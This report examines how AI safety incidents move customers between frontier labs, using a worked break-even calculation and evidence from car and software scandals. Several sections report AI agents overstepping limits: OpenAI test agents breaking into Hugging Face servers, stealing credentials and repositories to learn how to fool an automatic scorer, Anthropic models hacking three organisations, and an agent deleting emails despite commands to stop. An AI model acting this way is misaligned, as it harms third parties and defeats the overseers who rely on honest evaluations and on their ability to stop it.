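# How AI safety incidents redistribute market share and reshape competitors' incentives

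## What counts as an incident, and how market share is measured

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known of these frontier labs are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They sell to many of the same customers, both individuals who use a chatbot and businesses that pay for subscriptions or build a model into their own software. A safety failure at one lab therefore matters to the others, since it could make them more careful or only bring them more customers.

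Diversion is the movement of customers from the company that had the incident to its competitors. Contagion is the loss of trust or business that competitors suffer because of that incident. Both can happen at once. A lab can sign up a rival's disappointed customers while checking its own systems for the same fault, and it can also lose customers if the public concludes that the whole technology is unsafe. When diversion dominates, a lab profits from a rival's failure and has a reason to look safer than the rival. It has a stake in the rival's safety as well as its own if contagion dominates.

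### Safety incidents

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system or its maker's handling of it causes harm, or in which the public learns that the system has escaped its intended limits. This is wider than the OECD's definition, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses for its survey of businesses. The OECD requires actual harm: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights or legal obligations, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A model that escapes a test without causing harm would not meet that definition, but customers might still want to know about it.

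Many incidents are accidents, in which a system does something its maker did not intend during testing or use. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a February 2026 case in which an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer rather than only answering questions) reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's director of AI alignment despite her commands to stop. In other incidents, what a chatbot writes harms users or the people around them. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic and violent text shortly after an update relaxed its filters. xAI removed the posts and suspended Grok's text replies for a time, according to Stanford HAI.

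Disputes over safety limits are borderline incidents because they don't have to involve anyone being hurt. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its model Fable, citing cybersecurity concerns. The two sides reached an agreement two weeks later, and according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), Anthropic added a guardrail that also blocks some harmless requests. Customers who lose a product in such a dispute, or come to distrust its maker, may switch to a competitor. The categories can also overlap. Critics of xAI argued that its decision to weaken the guardrails had made the harm predictable, so the Grok affair was also a dispute over safety limits.

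The usual source for how often incidents happen is the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near harms. By Stanford HAI's count, it recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022. For 2026, the number of new entries is only a rough substitute for an annual total. Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the database's editors created 109 new entries from February to April, and they created another 148 from May to July. By mid-November the numbering had reached 1828, or about 467 new entries since the start of February.

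That number should not go on the same chart as the 362, because the entries include old events, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021, and a cluster from Kosovo that Atherton found by looking for it. He warns against reading the additions as a measure of how often harm occurs. Human editors also rely heavily on English-language media and on cases that attract attention.

Other counts differ mostly because they measure different things. The OECD's automated monitor, which scans news in many languages, found 435 incidents in January 2026. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%*, 2026). In September, Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens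 of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved unexpectedly.

Very few of these events can have changed market share. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and analysed failures of chatbots and similar text systems from the deploying organisation's standpoint. Reputational damage was the main harm in almost 90% of cases, and financial loss was the main harm in only two cases. The organisation left the system unchanged in 69% of cases and shut it down in 12%. *RealHarm* acknowledges that its sample inflates the share of reputational damage because it includes only failures that became public. Even so, the typical incident probably has no visible effect on sales, so the evidence on market share has to come from a small number of large cases.

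### The Hugging Face breach

One of those cases has an unusually full public record. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run or alter them). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and a more capable prototype it never meant to release. The test measured hacking skill, and OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for it.

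The core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to look more closely, and on 20 July they found that their own agents had carried out the attack.

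Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said its models had also used four accounts on four other services.

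More embarrassing facts came out on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page report and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested. An OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool had raised an alarm about suspicious activity, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. OpenAI had said in July that the models were looking for the answers to the test, but METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

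Customers who followed the news in July thus knew about an accident. By the end of August, they could also know that the company had missed warnings. This matters for measuring their reaction, because customers respond to disclosures, not to the event itself. Buie-Moltz, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, quotes the business professor Chris Parker, who compares the situation to product recalls, where the company may know of a defect that neither customers nor regulators can observe. If a lab loses customers by being candid, a lab that keeps quiet has an advantage, at least until someone finds out.

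Other labs soon disclosed incidents too. At the end of July, Anthropic announced that its own models had hacked into three organisations during testing. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported that Anthropic found the cases in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, which it began in response to OpenAI's incident. Meta made a similar admission within weeks. Anthropic can therefore serve as an unaffected comparison to OpenAI for little more than a week.

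A small amount of business also shifted during the incident itself. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which are closed models that customers can use only through the maker's or a licensee's service. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models refused much of the work because requests full of real attack commands triggered their safeguards. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

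### Measures of market share

No single number fully measures a lab's market share, and the available measures change at different speeds after an incident, with app downloads changing fastest. App stores do not publish exact daily downloads for each app, so the usual figures are estimates that Sensor Tower, a market-research company, makes from data such as store rankings and samples of users. A jump in downloads after a rival's scandal shows that people installed an app, but they may never open it again, and they may keep the rival's app on the same phone. Downloads also exclude people who use a chatbot in a web browser and most of what businesses buy.

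Counts of active users, the people who open a service at least once in a given day, week or month, reflect actual use more closely. Sensor Tower estimates these too, and labs sometimes announce their own totals. But a person who asks one question a week counts the same as one who works with the model all day, and someone who uses two chatbots counts once for each. A paying customer who cancels but keeps using the free version still counts as an active user.

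Among businesses, market share can be measured from payment records as adoption share, the percentage of businesses in a sample that pay a given AI company in a month. The best-known series covers more than 85,000 American businesses and comes from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software. According to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026), software reads the individual lines of receipts and bills in the company's transaction data. A business counts toward a lab's share if it has paid the lab for subscriptions or for tokens, the small pieces of text by which labs bill automated use. In August 2026, 43.8% of the businesses paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

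One business can pay several labs, so one lab's adoption share can rise without another's falling. Suppose 40 of 100 businesses pay OpenAI and 30 pay Anthropic. If five of OpenAI's customers add an Anthropic subscription as a backup, Anthropic's share rises to 35% while OpenAI's stays at 40%. No customer has left OpenAI, though readers of a headline about Anthropic's gain might assume some had.

Ramp's sample contains only businesses that use its cards and bill payment, and it misses free tools and anything those businesses buy elsewhere. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's figure for businesses paying for any AI, 55.9% in September 2026, with the US Census Bureau's figure for businesses using AI, 19.8% in early May. The questions and dates differ, so error alone doesn't explain the gap. Still, Ramp overgeneralizes when it writes "U.S. businesses" to mean its own customers.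 The omission of free tools especially lowers Google's measured share, because many firms get its Gemini models free with their office software. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* acknowledges that the index probably undercounts them.

Some adoption figures cannot show a loss of customers. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* calls a business an "adopter" if it has ever paid for an AI service, and a "user" if it pays during the period being measured. A business that stops paying after a scandal therefore drops out of the user count but stays in the adopter count.

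Adoption share still counts a company as a customer if it halves its use of a model without cancelling, whereas spending can show the cutback. But spending also changes with price. Between two readings on Ramp's index page, the average price businesses paid OpenAI per million tokens fell from $0.80 to $0.46, or by about 42%. At constant use, spending on those tokens would have fallen by the same percentage without any loss of trust. Payment data also reveals little about the use of open-weight models. When Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, it did not need to buy access from Z.ai, so a payment index would have missed the switch.

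Overlapping events make market share in the summer of 2026 even harder to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the month of the breach, so its July figures reflect both. Anthropic's may include a recovery from the suspension of Fable. In June, Ramp also changed how it tracks payments to AI companies, according to its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* Figures from before and after the change are comparable only if the earlier ones also use the new method. Researchers often handle such complications with a difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. But after Anthropic's disclosure, hardly any of the leading labs could serve as the unaffected group.

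### From an incident to the competitors' response

Whether customers move to a competitor or turn away from AI depends partly on collective reputation, the standing that companies share because outsiders judge them as a group. Investors may react within hours, well before monthly sales figures exist. For companies with traded shares, an event study can measure that reaction by estimating how far the share price departs from its expected path around a piece of news. Researchers need to choose the start date carefully. If a study of the Hugging Face breach started on 16 July, it would begin five days before the public knew that OpenAI was involved.

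Regulators and courts can extend the consequences of an incident to companies that had no part in it. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach as a reason for it. As Buie-Moltz describes it, the bill would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, whether or not their own models had ever escaped.

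How competitors respond to an incident affects the odds of another. Anthropic's search through its test runs was a cautious response, and it caused the company some embarrassment of its own. A lab may instead speed up to win customers while its rival is in trouble. Some labs' safety policies contain a competitor clause, which lets the lab lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparable model with weaker ones.

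## How a competitor gains or loses customers: a worked calculation

After an incident at one lab, its competitors can win customers through diversion and lose them through contagion. A short calculation shows when the gains exceed the losses. The example is original to this report, and its figures are hypothetical.

### The break-even condition

Company A has the incident. Beforehand, A holds a share *a* of all customers and its competitor B holds a share *b*. A fraction *l* of A's customers leave because of the incident, and a fraction *d* of those leavers go to B. Meanwhile a fraction *k* of B's own customers give up AI services altogether. B therefore wins *d × l × a* customers and loses *k × b*, so it gains on balance only if

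*d × l × a > k × b*

Dividing both sides by *b* gives the break-even value of *k*, *(d × l × a) / b*. If a larger fraction of B's customers quit, B ends up with fewer customers than it had before its rival's incident.

Economists call *d* a diversion ratio and use it mostly to judge mergers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluating Competition Among Firms* defines it as the fraction of one product's lost unit sales that would go to a second product after a change in terms, such as a price increase. People who leave over safety may choose differently from people who leave over price, so a ratio estimated from price changes is only a rough guide to where customers go after a safety incident.

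The term is also ambiguous, as *The Diversion Story* (ten Kate and Niels, 2014) points out. It can mean the fraction of A's departing customers who switch to B, or B's extra sales as a fraction of A's lost sales. If a business cancels a $100 subscription with A and buys an $80 one from B, the fraction is 100% under the first definition and 80% under the second. Here the term means the fraction of customers.

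### An example with three companies

Suppose that A has 40,000 customers, B has 50,000 and a small company, C, has 10,000. After the incident, A loses 5% of its customers, or 2,000. Of these, 1,200 go to B, 400 go to C and 400 stop using AI services, so *d* is 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C.

If *k* is 3%, B loses 1.5 of its own customers and wins only 1.2, which leaves it with 49.7. C loses 0.3 and wins 0.4. If *k* is 1%, both competitors gain.

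| | Before | After, *k* = 3% | After, *k* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 (40%) | 38.0 (38.9%) | 38.0 (38.4%) |
| B | 50 (50%) | 49.7 (50.8%) | 50.7 (51.2%) |
| C | 10 (10%) | 10.1 (10.3%) | 10.3 (10.4%) |
| All customers | 100 | 97.8 | 99.0 |

B's market share rises in both cases, even though B loses customers in one of them. In that case the whole market has shrunk to 97.8, and 49.7 is a larger share of 97.8 than 50 was of 100. B loses customers once *k* passes 2.4%, but its market share still rises as long as *k* is below 7%. Between those values, B would appear on a chart of market share to have gained from the scandal, even though it had lost customers.

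In a growing market, by contrast, a lab can lose market share after a rival's incident without losing customers. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimated traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to many different AI models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the share of traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but their use rose nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week.

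C can withstand more contagion than B, since its break-even *k* is 4%. It has few customers to lose, so a small inflow offsets a high rate of quitting. But this advantage depends on the example's assumption that C attracts a quarter of those who switch, although it serves only a sixth of the customers outside A.

A common shortcut in merger cases, which Collins teaches at Georgetown University's law school, is to assume that departing customers spread across the remaining companies in proportion to market share. B would then receive about 1.33 customers and C about 0.27, and the break-even *k* would be about 2.7% for both. Small competitors gain more easily only if they attract more than their proportional share of departing customers, which they might well do after a safety incident if they are known for caution. Vassallo concluded that relying on the shortcut can put the results of a merger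 analysis in doubt.

The break-even *k* also depends on A's size. If A had started with 10 customers instead of 40 and lost the same 5%, with a fifth of the leavers again quitting AI, every competitor's break-even *k* would be about 0.4% under the proportional rule. An incident at a small company gives competitors few customers to win, but it may frighten their own customers as much as an incident at a large one.

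### Who leaves, and where they can go

Switching costs keep *l* down. Taboga lists several for AI: chat histories that a new provider lacks, coding tools connected to a firm's own systems, access rules, and prompts and tests tuned to one model's behaviour. Customers will still switch if the reward is large enough. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

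Sources disagree about how high switching costs are. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of moving between Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, minimal. *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* (Andrews, 2026) adds that people can take their chat histories and prompts with them. Switching is probably easier in these cases than in others. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) suggests that companies switch more slowly once they have tested a model and built it into their systems. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) observes that Google and Microsoft also keep customers by including AI in office software.

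A customer who gives up AI altogether doesn't have to set up a new system, as one who switches to a competitor does. High switching costs should therefore reduce diversion more than contagion, which is bad for competitors.

Similarity between products affects *d* because customers switch more readily between products of similar quality and price. But AI models with similar test scores can still suit different people. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined daily use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, around the release of three new models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, people used its predecessor less, but use of rival models did not visibly change. Use of two new Google models also grew quickly without any obvious loss to competitors.

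If customers reacted to a faulty model as they did to those releases, many would simply pick another model from the same company. That seems less likely when the scandal concerns the company's conduct, because it then damages the reputation of all its models. Fradkin's before-and-after comparison may also have missed some switching, since OpenRouter was growing fast. Similarity can also hurt competitors. The American Marketing Association's *Brands may suffer impact from rivals bad press* (2017) summarises research on car recalls, which found that bad publicity was more likely to hurt other brands from the same country. A close competitor may thus have both a high *d* and a high *k*.

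B also needs enough computing capacity to serve the newcomers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, paused new subscriptions within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity, according to Taboga. Anthropic restricted use of Claude in March 2026 after a record number of people joined, according to The Independent's *Anthropic throttles Claude as demand for ChatGPT rival surges* (2026).

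In the example, if B had room for only 0.8 of the 1.2 customers who wanted to join, its break-even *k* would drop from 2.4% to 1.6%. The rest would go to C, return to A or wait. Overcrowding can also drive away B's existing customers. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes an outage that locked out Claude's users just as newcomers were arriving. In B's totals, someone who cancels over such an outage looks the same as someone lost to contagion, even though the rival's incident did not worry them.

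### Customers with several suppliers

The calculation's least realistic assumption is that each customer has exactly one supplier. In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot and 6% Claude. The percentages for all seven chatbots in the survey add up to 116%. Only about half of adults used any chatbot, according to Pew's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), so the average user had tried more than two.

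Businesses have moved the same way. At the start of 2024, only 3% of OpenAI's customers in Ramp's payment records also paid Anthropic, and by September 22% did (Ramp, 2024). The overlap is now far larger. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI at all. The two labs' shares add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses must have paid both, which is at least 70% of OpenAI's customers.

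Suppose 100 of those customers, picked at random, cancelled with OpenAI. At least about 70 would already be paying Anthropic, so Anthropic could gain at most about 30 new customers. It might still get more work and more money from all 100. Counting customers would therefore make diversion look small even if much of the spending had moved.

Having two suppliers also makes it easier to shift work from one to the other without cancelling either. The app-analytics company Apptopia found that people who used ChatGPT and then downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. In the calculation, those people still count as A's customers. But a lab that charges by use could lose more revenue from a cutback of that size among many customers than from a few cancellations.

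### Whether the fault looks particular or common

Contagion depends largely on what customers believe went wrong. If an employee at A ignored an alarm, B's customers can reasonably conclude that B employs more careful people. If A's model cheated on a test because of how all labs train their models, B's customers have reason to worry about B's model too.

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff let the test continue after a warning, but the models' attempts to fool the scorer pointed to a weakness that other labs might share. Anthropic's similar admission then made it harder to treat the problem as OpenAI's alone. In the calculation, *k* may have risen within days, after some of OpenAI's customers had already chosen a new supplier.

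Even frightened customers may stay if they cannot easily do without AI. A company that has built its product on a model would have to withdraw or rebuild it, while someone who uses a free chatbot for recipes can stop at once. *k* can therefore differ between competitors, although the example gives B and C the same value. A lab that sells mainly to software companies may lose few customers even when the same fear makes most users of a rival's consumer app leave.

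### Which quantities can be observed

The starting shares *a* and *b* are the easiest to estimate, from surveys and payment records. The fraction *l* is harder to estimate because some customers leave every month even without an incident. *Anthropic's breakout month*, from Ramp, puts the normal rate in early 2026 at about 4% of business customers a month for both OpenAI and Anthropic. If 5% cancelled in the month after an incident, only about one percentage point would be above the normal rate, and a price change or a rival's new model could explain even that.

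An incident can also lose a lab potential customers. According to Ramp, Anthropic won about 70% of first-time business buyers who chose between it and OpenAI in early 2026. If a scandal changed that percentage, one lab would gain customers the other would otherwise have won, even if no existing customers cancelled.

*d* can't be calculated from published figures. Ramp argued in *Anthropic's breakout month* that businesses were not replacing OpenAI with Anthropic, since the two labs lost customers at nearly the same rate. But OpenAI had about twice as many customers, so a 4% loss meant that about 1.5% of all businesses in the sample left OpenAI and 0.7% left Anthropic. Equal rates are therefore consistent with a net movement of customers from OpenAI to Anthropic. Ramp's better evidence is that 79% of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI.

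By May, Ramp was reporting that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. That percentage measures where Anthropic's customers came from, but *d* depends on where another lab's departing customers went. We can't work out *d* from the monthly totals either. In April 2026 Anthropic's adoption share rose by 3.8 percentage points, OpenAI's fell by 2.9, and the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by 0.2. Businesses may have moved directly from OpenAI to Anthropic, or some that paid both may have dropped OpenAI while others added Anthropic. To separate these cases, a researcher would have to follow the same businesses from month to month, which Ramp's transaction records should allow.

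OpenRouter's figures are daily and include open-weight models, but they exclude the labs' own chatbots and large companies with negotiated contracts. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* describes the platform's buyers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability. These buyers can easily switch models, so their reaction to an incident would probably overstate how quickly other businesses switch.

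*k* is the hardest quantity to observe, because a business that stops paying for AI may have given it up, or its employees may have switched to free tools and personal accounts. Growth also hides contagion. The share of businesses paying for any AI rose by one percentage point in October 2026. If it had been on course to rise by two points and a scare had kept one business in a hundred from signing up, the recorded rise would have been the same, and nobody would have seen a customer quit.

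## What scandals in other industries did to competitors

Fast growth makes contagion hard to see in AI. It is easier to measure among carmakers, airlines and software companies, because records of their sales or share prices go back decades and many of their scandals broke on a known day. Researchers have used those scandals to work out when contagion outweighs diversion. Most call contagion "spillover" or "stigma", and diversion "substitution", "switching" or "competition".

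### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 500,000 diesel cars with software that made them look cleaner in tests than they were on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception two days later. The agency had not accused BMW, Mercedes-Benz or Smart, which, unlike Audi and Porsche, do not belong to the Volkswagen group. A BMW had passed the university test that led to the discovery.

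*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) first used a difference-in-differences to compare those three makes' American sales growth with that of non-German makes before and after the scandal. The two groups had followed similar trends until then. Afterwards, the German makes' annual growth fell by 9.2 percentage points relative to the others. The fall was still 8.4 points when diesel cars were excluded, so buyers turning away from diesel can explain little of it.

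This comparison is flawed because the scandal affected every carmaker. Some people who would have bought a Volkswagen bought a Ford or a Toyota instead, which raised sales in the comparison group. But if Volkswagen's lost customers preferred another German car, diversion alone should have made the other German makes grow faster than the non-German ones. The other German makes grew more slowly, so contagion must have hurt them.

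To measure the two forces separately, Bachmann and colleagues estimated a model of how American households choose cars. It predicts choices from a car's price, weight, power and fuel economy, and from the household's income, size and age. Surveyed buyers also named the other car they had "most seriously considered", which shows what Volkswagen's customers would probably have bought instead. The model allows the appeal of Volkswagen, of other German makes and of diesel engines to change after the scandal.

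By this estimate, the scandal lowered consumers' valuation of the other German makes' cars by $2,057 on average. The Volkswagen group's own cars lost $3,057, only about 50% more. Reputational damage alone would have cut the other German makes' annual sales by 34.6%, but customers leaving Volkswagen added 11.0%, for a net loss of 23.5%. These companies would have broken even if contagion had cut their sales by about 11%, but it cut them by about three times that. Japanese, Korean and American makes gained only 0.6% to 0.7% in sales from Volkswagen's lost customers.

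These figures come from a 2021 revision. An earlier version of the paper, by Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2017), gives a very different split.

| Effect on BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart | Earlier version (2016 market) | Revised version (2014 market) |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged reputation | −472,084 cars (−$26.5 billion) | −244,607 cars (−$11.2 billion) |
| Flight from diesel | −30,609 cars (−$0.7 billion) | +1,300 cars (+$0.1 billion) |
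| Diversion from Volkswagen | +398,032 cars (+$22.0 billion) | +77,342 cars (+$3.4 billion) |
| Net effect | −104,661 cars (−$5.2 billion) | −165,965 cars (−$7.7 billion) |

The two versions simulate different years and also differ in how readily buyers swap one German car for another. The earlier model had no survey answers about second choices and treated German cars as very close substitutes. It therefore predicted that a great many of Volkswagen's lost customers would switch to BMW and Mercedes-Benz, so only a huge loss of reputation could explain why those companies' sales fell. It also implies, which is hard to believe, that the Volkswagen brand would have sold about 989,000 cars in America in 2016, instead of 323,000, if its own appeal had not dropped. The revised split is better supported, and the journal article, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), kept its main figures.

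All three calculations show that the other German makers lost sales, but the size of the loss is uncertain even after the revision. The net loss is 23.5% in the revised model and 13% in the earlier version. The simple comparison of growth rates gives about 9%, though it should roughly match the revised net loss because non-German makes gained so little. In the main version of the model, the fall in the other German makes' appeal is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

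Buyers who avoided BMW and Mercedes-Benz don't seem to have thought those companies had cheated too. Google searches for Volkswagen soared in the week of the news, while searches for the other two stayed within their normal range. On Twitter, negative posts about Volkswagen jumped. Negative posts about the other German makes didn't increase, but the share of positive ones fell by 3.5 percentage points, from about 12%. *How the Volkswagen Scandal Turned 'Made in Germany' Into a Liability*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers, says the public mostly understood that only Volkswagen was involved. Accusations against Mercedes-Benz and BMW surfaced in 2017 and 2018, after the sales data end.

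The more likely explanation is collective reputation. German carmakers had long advertised "German engineering", and Volkswagen's fraud damaged that shared selling point. A scandal can therefore hurt a competitor even when customers have learned nothing new about that competitor.

### Recalls of cars and butter

Carmakers recall faulty cars far more often than they commit frauds as large as Volkswagen's. Borah and Tellis (2016), in *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, followed online complaints about 48 models from Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler during a series of recalls. A rise in complaints about one model predicted a later rise in complaints about the same brand's other models and about similar models from competing brands. Complaints spread between brands most strongly when both came from the same country, and more from a dominant brand to a lesser one than the other way round.

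According to the University of Washington, where Borah taught, the complaints that followed a rival's recall reduced an innocent company's market value by an average of $7.3 million over six days, a tiny loss for a large carmaker. Sales also fell, and Borah and Tellis estimate that online complaints made the effect of recalls on sales about 4.5 times as large.

Toyota's recalls reduced complaints about Chrysler, the only American brand in the study, and raised its sales and market value for a while. The other three brands were Japanese, so the study cannot show whether Chrysler gained because it was American or for another reason specific to the company.

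Giannetti and Srinivasan (2021), in *The cloud and its silver lining*, reached the opposite conclusion about brands from the same country. They examined monthly US sales of 124 car models between 2006 and 2015, a period with 559 sizeable recalls. After a recall, the same brand's other models sold worse, but models from other companies from the same country sold better. In 2010, for example, Toyota recalled cars with faulty accelerators, and Honda's Accord overtook the Toyota Camry, usually America's best-selling car. Giannetti and Srinivasan suggest that people who give up on a Camry look for the same strengths in a car from another Japanese maker.

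Heavy advertising and high prices reduced the gain. Giannetti and Srinivasan had expected customers to think that a company that suddenly advertised more after a rival's recall was trying to exploit the rival's misfortune.

Both studies could be right, because they cover different periods after a recall. Complaints spread within days, whereas Giannetti and Srinivasan related each month's sales to all recalls in the previous year. Over that longer period, buyers may have stopped worrying about Japanese cars in general while still avoiding the recalled model. An ordinary fault is also weaker evidence of a company's character than years of deliberate cheating, which may be why other Japanese carmakers did better after Toyota's recalls than other German carmakers did after Volkswagen's scandal.

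*Measuring the short-term spillover impact of a product recall on a brand* (Mackalski and Belisle, 2015) again used a difference-in-differences analysis, this time to study a 2003 recall of butter by the American brand Land O'Lakes. The recall briefly hurt private labels, the products that shops sell under their own names, as well as Land O'Lakes' other products, but it did not hurt competing brands. Shoppers may have suspected that the shops' own butter came from the same dairies as Land O'Lakes, whereas competing brands clearly had different makers.

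### Close competitors and the U-shape

*When an industry peer is accused of financial misconduct* (Naumovska and Lavie, 2021) examines whether contagion or diversion grows faster as a competitor's products become more similar to the culprit's. The study covers 242 listed American software companies between 1991 and 2001, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission took action in 16 cases of false financial reporting.

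Naumovska and Lavie sorted the companies' products into 464 functions and scored the overlap between each accused company and each of its rivals from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They used an event study to measure how share prices moved over the three days around the regulator's announcement.

Accused companies lost an average of 30.8% of their value, or $447 million, and their rivals lost 2.0%, or $78 million each, according to Naumovska's *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain* in INSEAD Knowledge. An accused company had about 76 rivals, so on these averages the rivals together lost nearly $6 billion, about 13 times as much as the accused company.

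Share prices fell most for rivals whose products overlapped moderately with the accused company's, and less for those with little or high overlap. A rival with little overlap loses little because investors hardly connect it with the accused company. At moderate overlap, investors suspect that the rival has manipulated its accounts too, but its products can't replace most of what the accused company sold, so it can expect few new customers. An increase in overlap from the average of 0.26 to 0.59 lowered a rival's share-price return by about another half a percentage point.

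At still higher overlap, the rival's products become real substitutes, and the customers it can expect to win begin to offset the suspicion. Rivals gained on balance above an overlap of 0.905. At 0.926, the gain was about 0.8 percentage points, or $30 million.

Only five or six of the roughly 76 rivals were that close, so the right-hand end of the U depends on a small group of companies in 16 cases. The exact threshold probably would not hold in another industry. The result also depends on how finely products are sorted. Bocconi University's *It Doesn't Always Hurt When a Company in Your Industry Is Caught* reports that the gains were less evident with 54 broad segments than with 464 functions.

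Most investors don't study products in such detail. Hedge funds and mutual funds increased their holdings in the closest rivals, while less specialised institutions, such as banks and insurers, did not. Some of the fall in rivals' share prices may therefore reflect investors' failure to tell companies apart, and the rivals' sales may never fall to match.

Other studies of misconduct give the U-shape mixed support. *The spillover effects of financial misconduct on the value of cash* finds evidence of both stigma and competition in how investors value the cash that innocent companies hold, and product similarity plays a part. But Banerjee, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *Information Complementarities and the Dynamics of Transparency Shock Spillovers*, found that misconduct at large American companies raised the cost of capital, the return that investors demand, more for close competitors than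 for distant ones, which is the reverse of what the right-hand side of the U would suggest. The findings may conflict only because the studies define closeness differently, since a close competitor within a broad industry could have just moderate overlap on Naumovska and Lavie's finer scale.

### Markets with few competitors

Even a company whose product is a perfect substitute gains little from a competitor's scandal if it shares the departing customers with dozens of others. In *Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals*, Goldman, Peyer and Stefanescu found that accusations of accounting fraud benefited rivals in less competitive industries, but that rivals' shareholders lost money in competitive ones.

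The break-even calculation shows one reason. Suppose *n* companies of equal size share a market and one of them has a scandal. A fraction *l* of its customers leave, a fraction *q* of those give up the product entirely, and the rest spread evenly over the other *n* − 1 companies. Each competitor breaks even if the fraction of its own customers who quit is

*k = l × (1 − q) / (n − 1)*

If 5% of the culprit's customers leave and a fifth of those quit the market, the break-even *k*, the share of its own customers a competitor can lose before it is worse off, is 2% with three equal-sized companies but only 0.2% with 21. With more competitors, each gains fewer new customers, but its existing customers are no less likely to leave. A new customer is also worth more where weak competition keeps prices well above costs.

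Studies of bankruptcies show a similar pattern. According to EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics*, rivals' share prices do better after a bankruptcy in concentrated industries, where a few companies hold most of the market. Concentration is usually measured by the Herfindahl index, the sum of the companies' squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly, 0.33 for three equal companies and 0.05 for 20. On average, the harm from contagion still seems to outweigh competitors' gains. In a 1997 study by Ferris, Jayaraman and Makhija, competitors together lost about $3.32 for every dollar that the bankrupt company lost.

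Goldman, Peyer and Stefanescu also found that contagion mattered more for rivals that investors knew little about, and for rivals whose shares had previously risen on the accused company's good earnings news. If investors had treated that good news as a sign that the rival was doing well, they had reason to treat the company's fraud as a bad sign.

### Severity, blame and a reputation for responsibility

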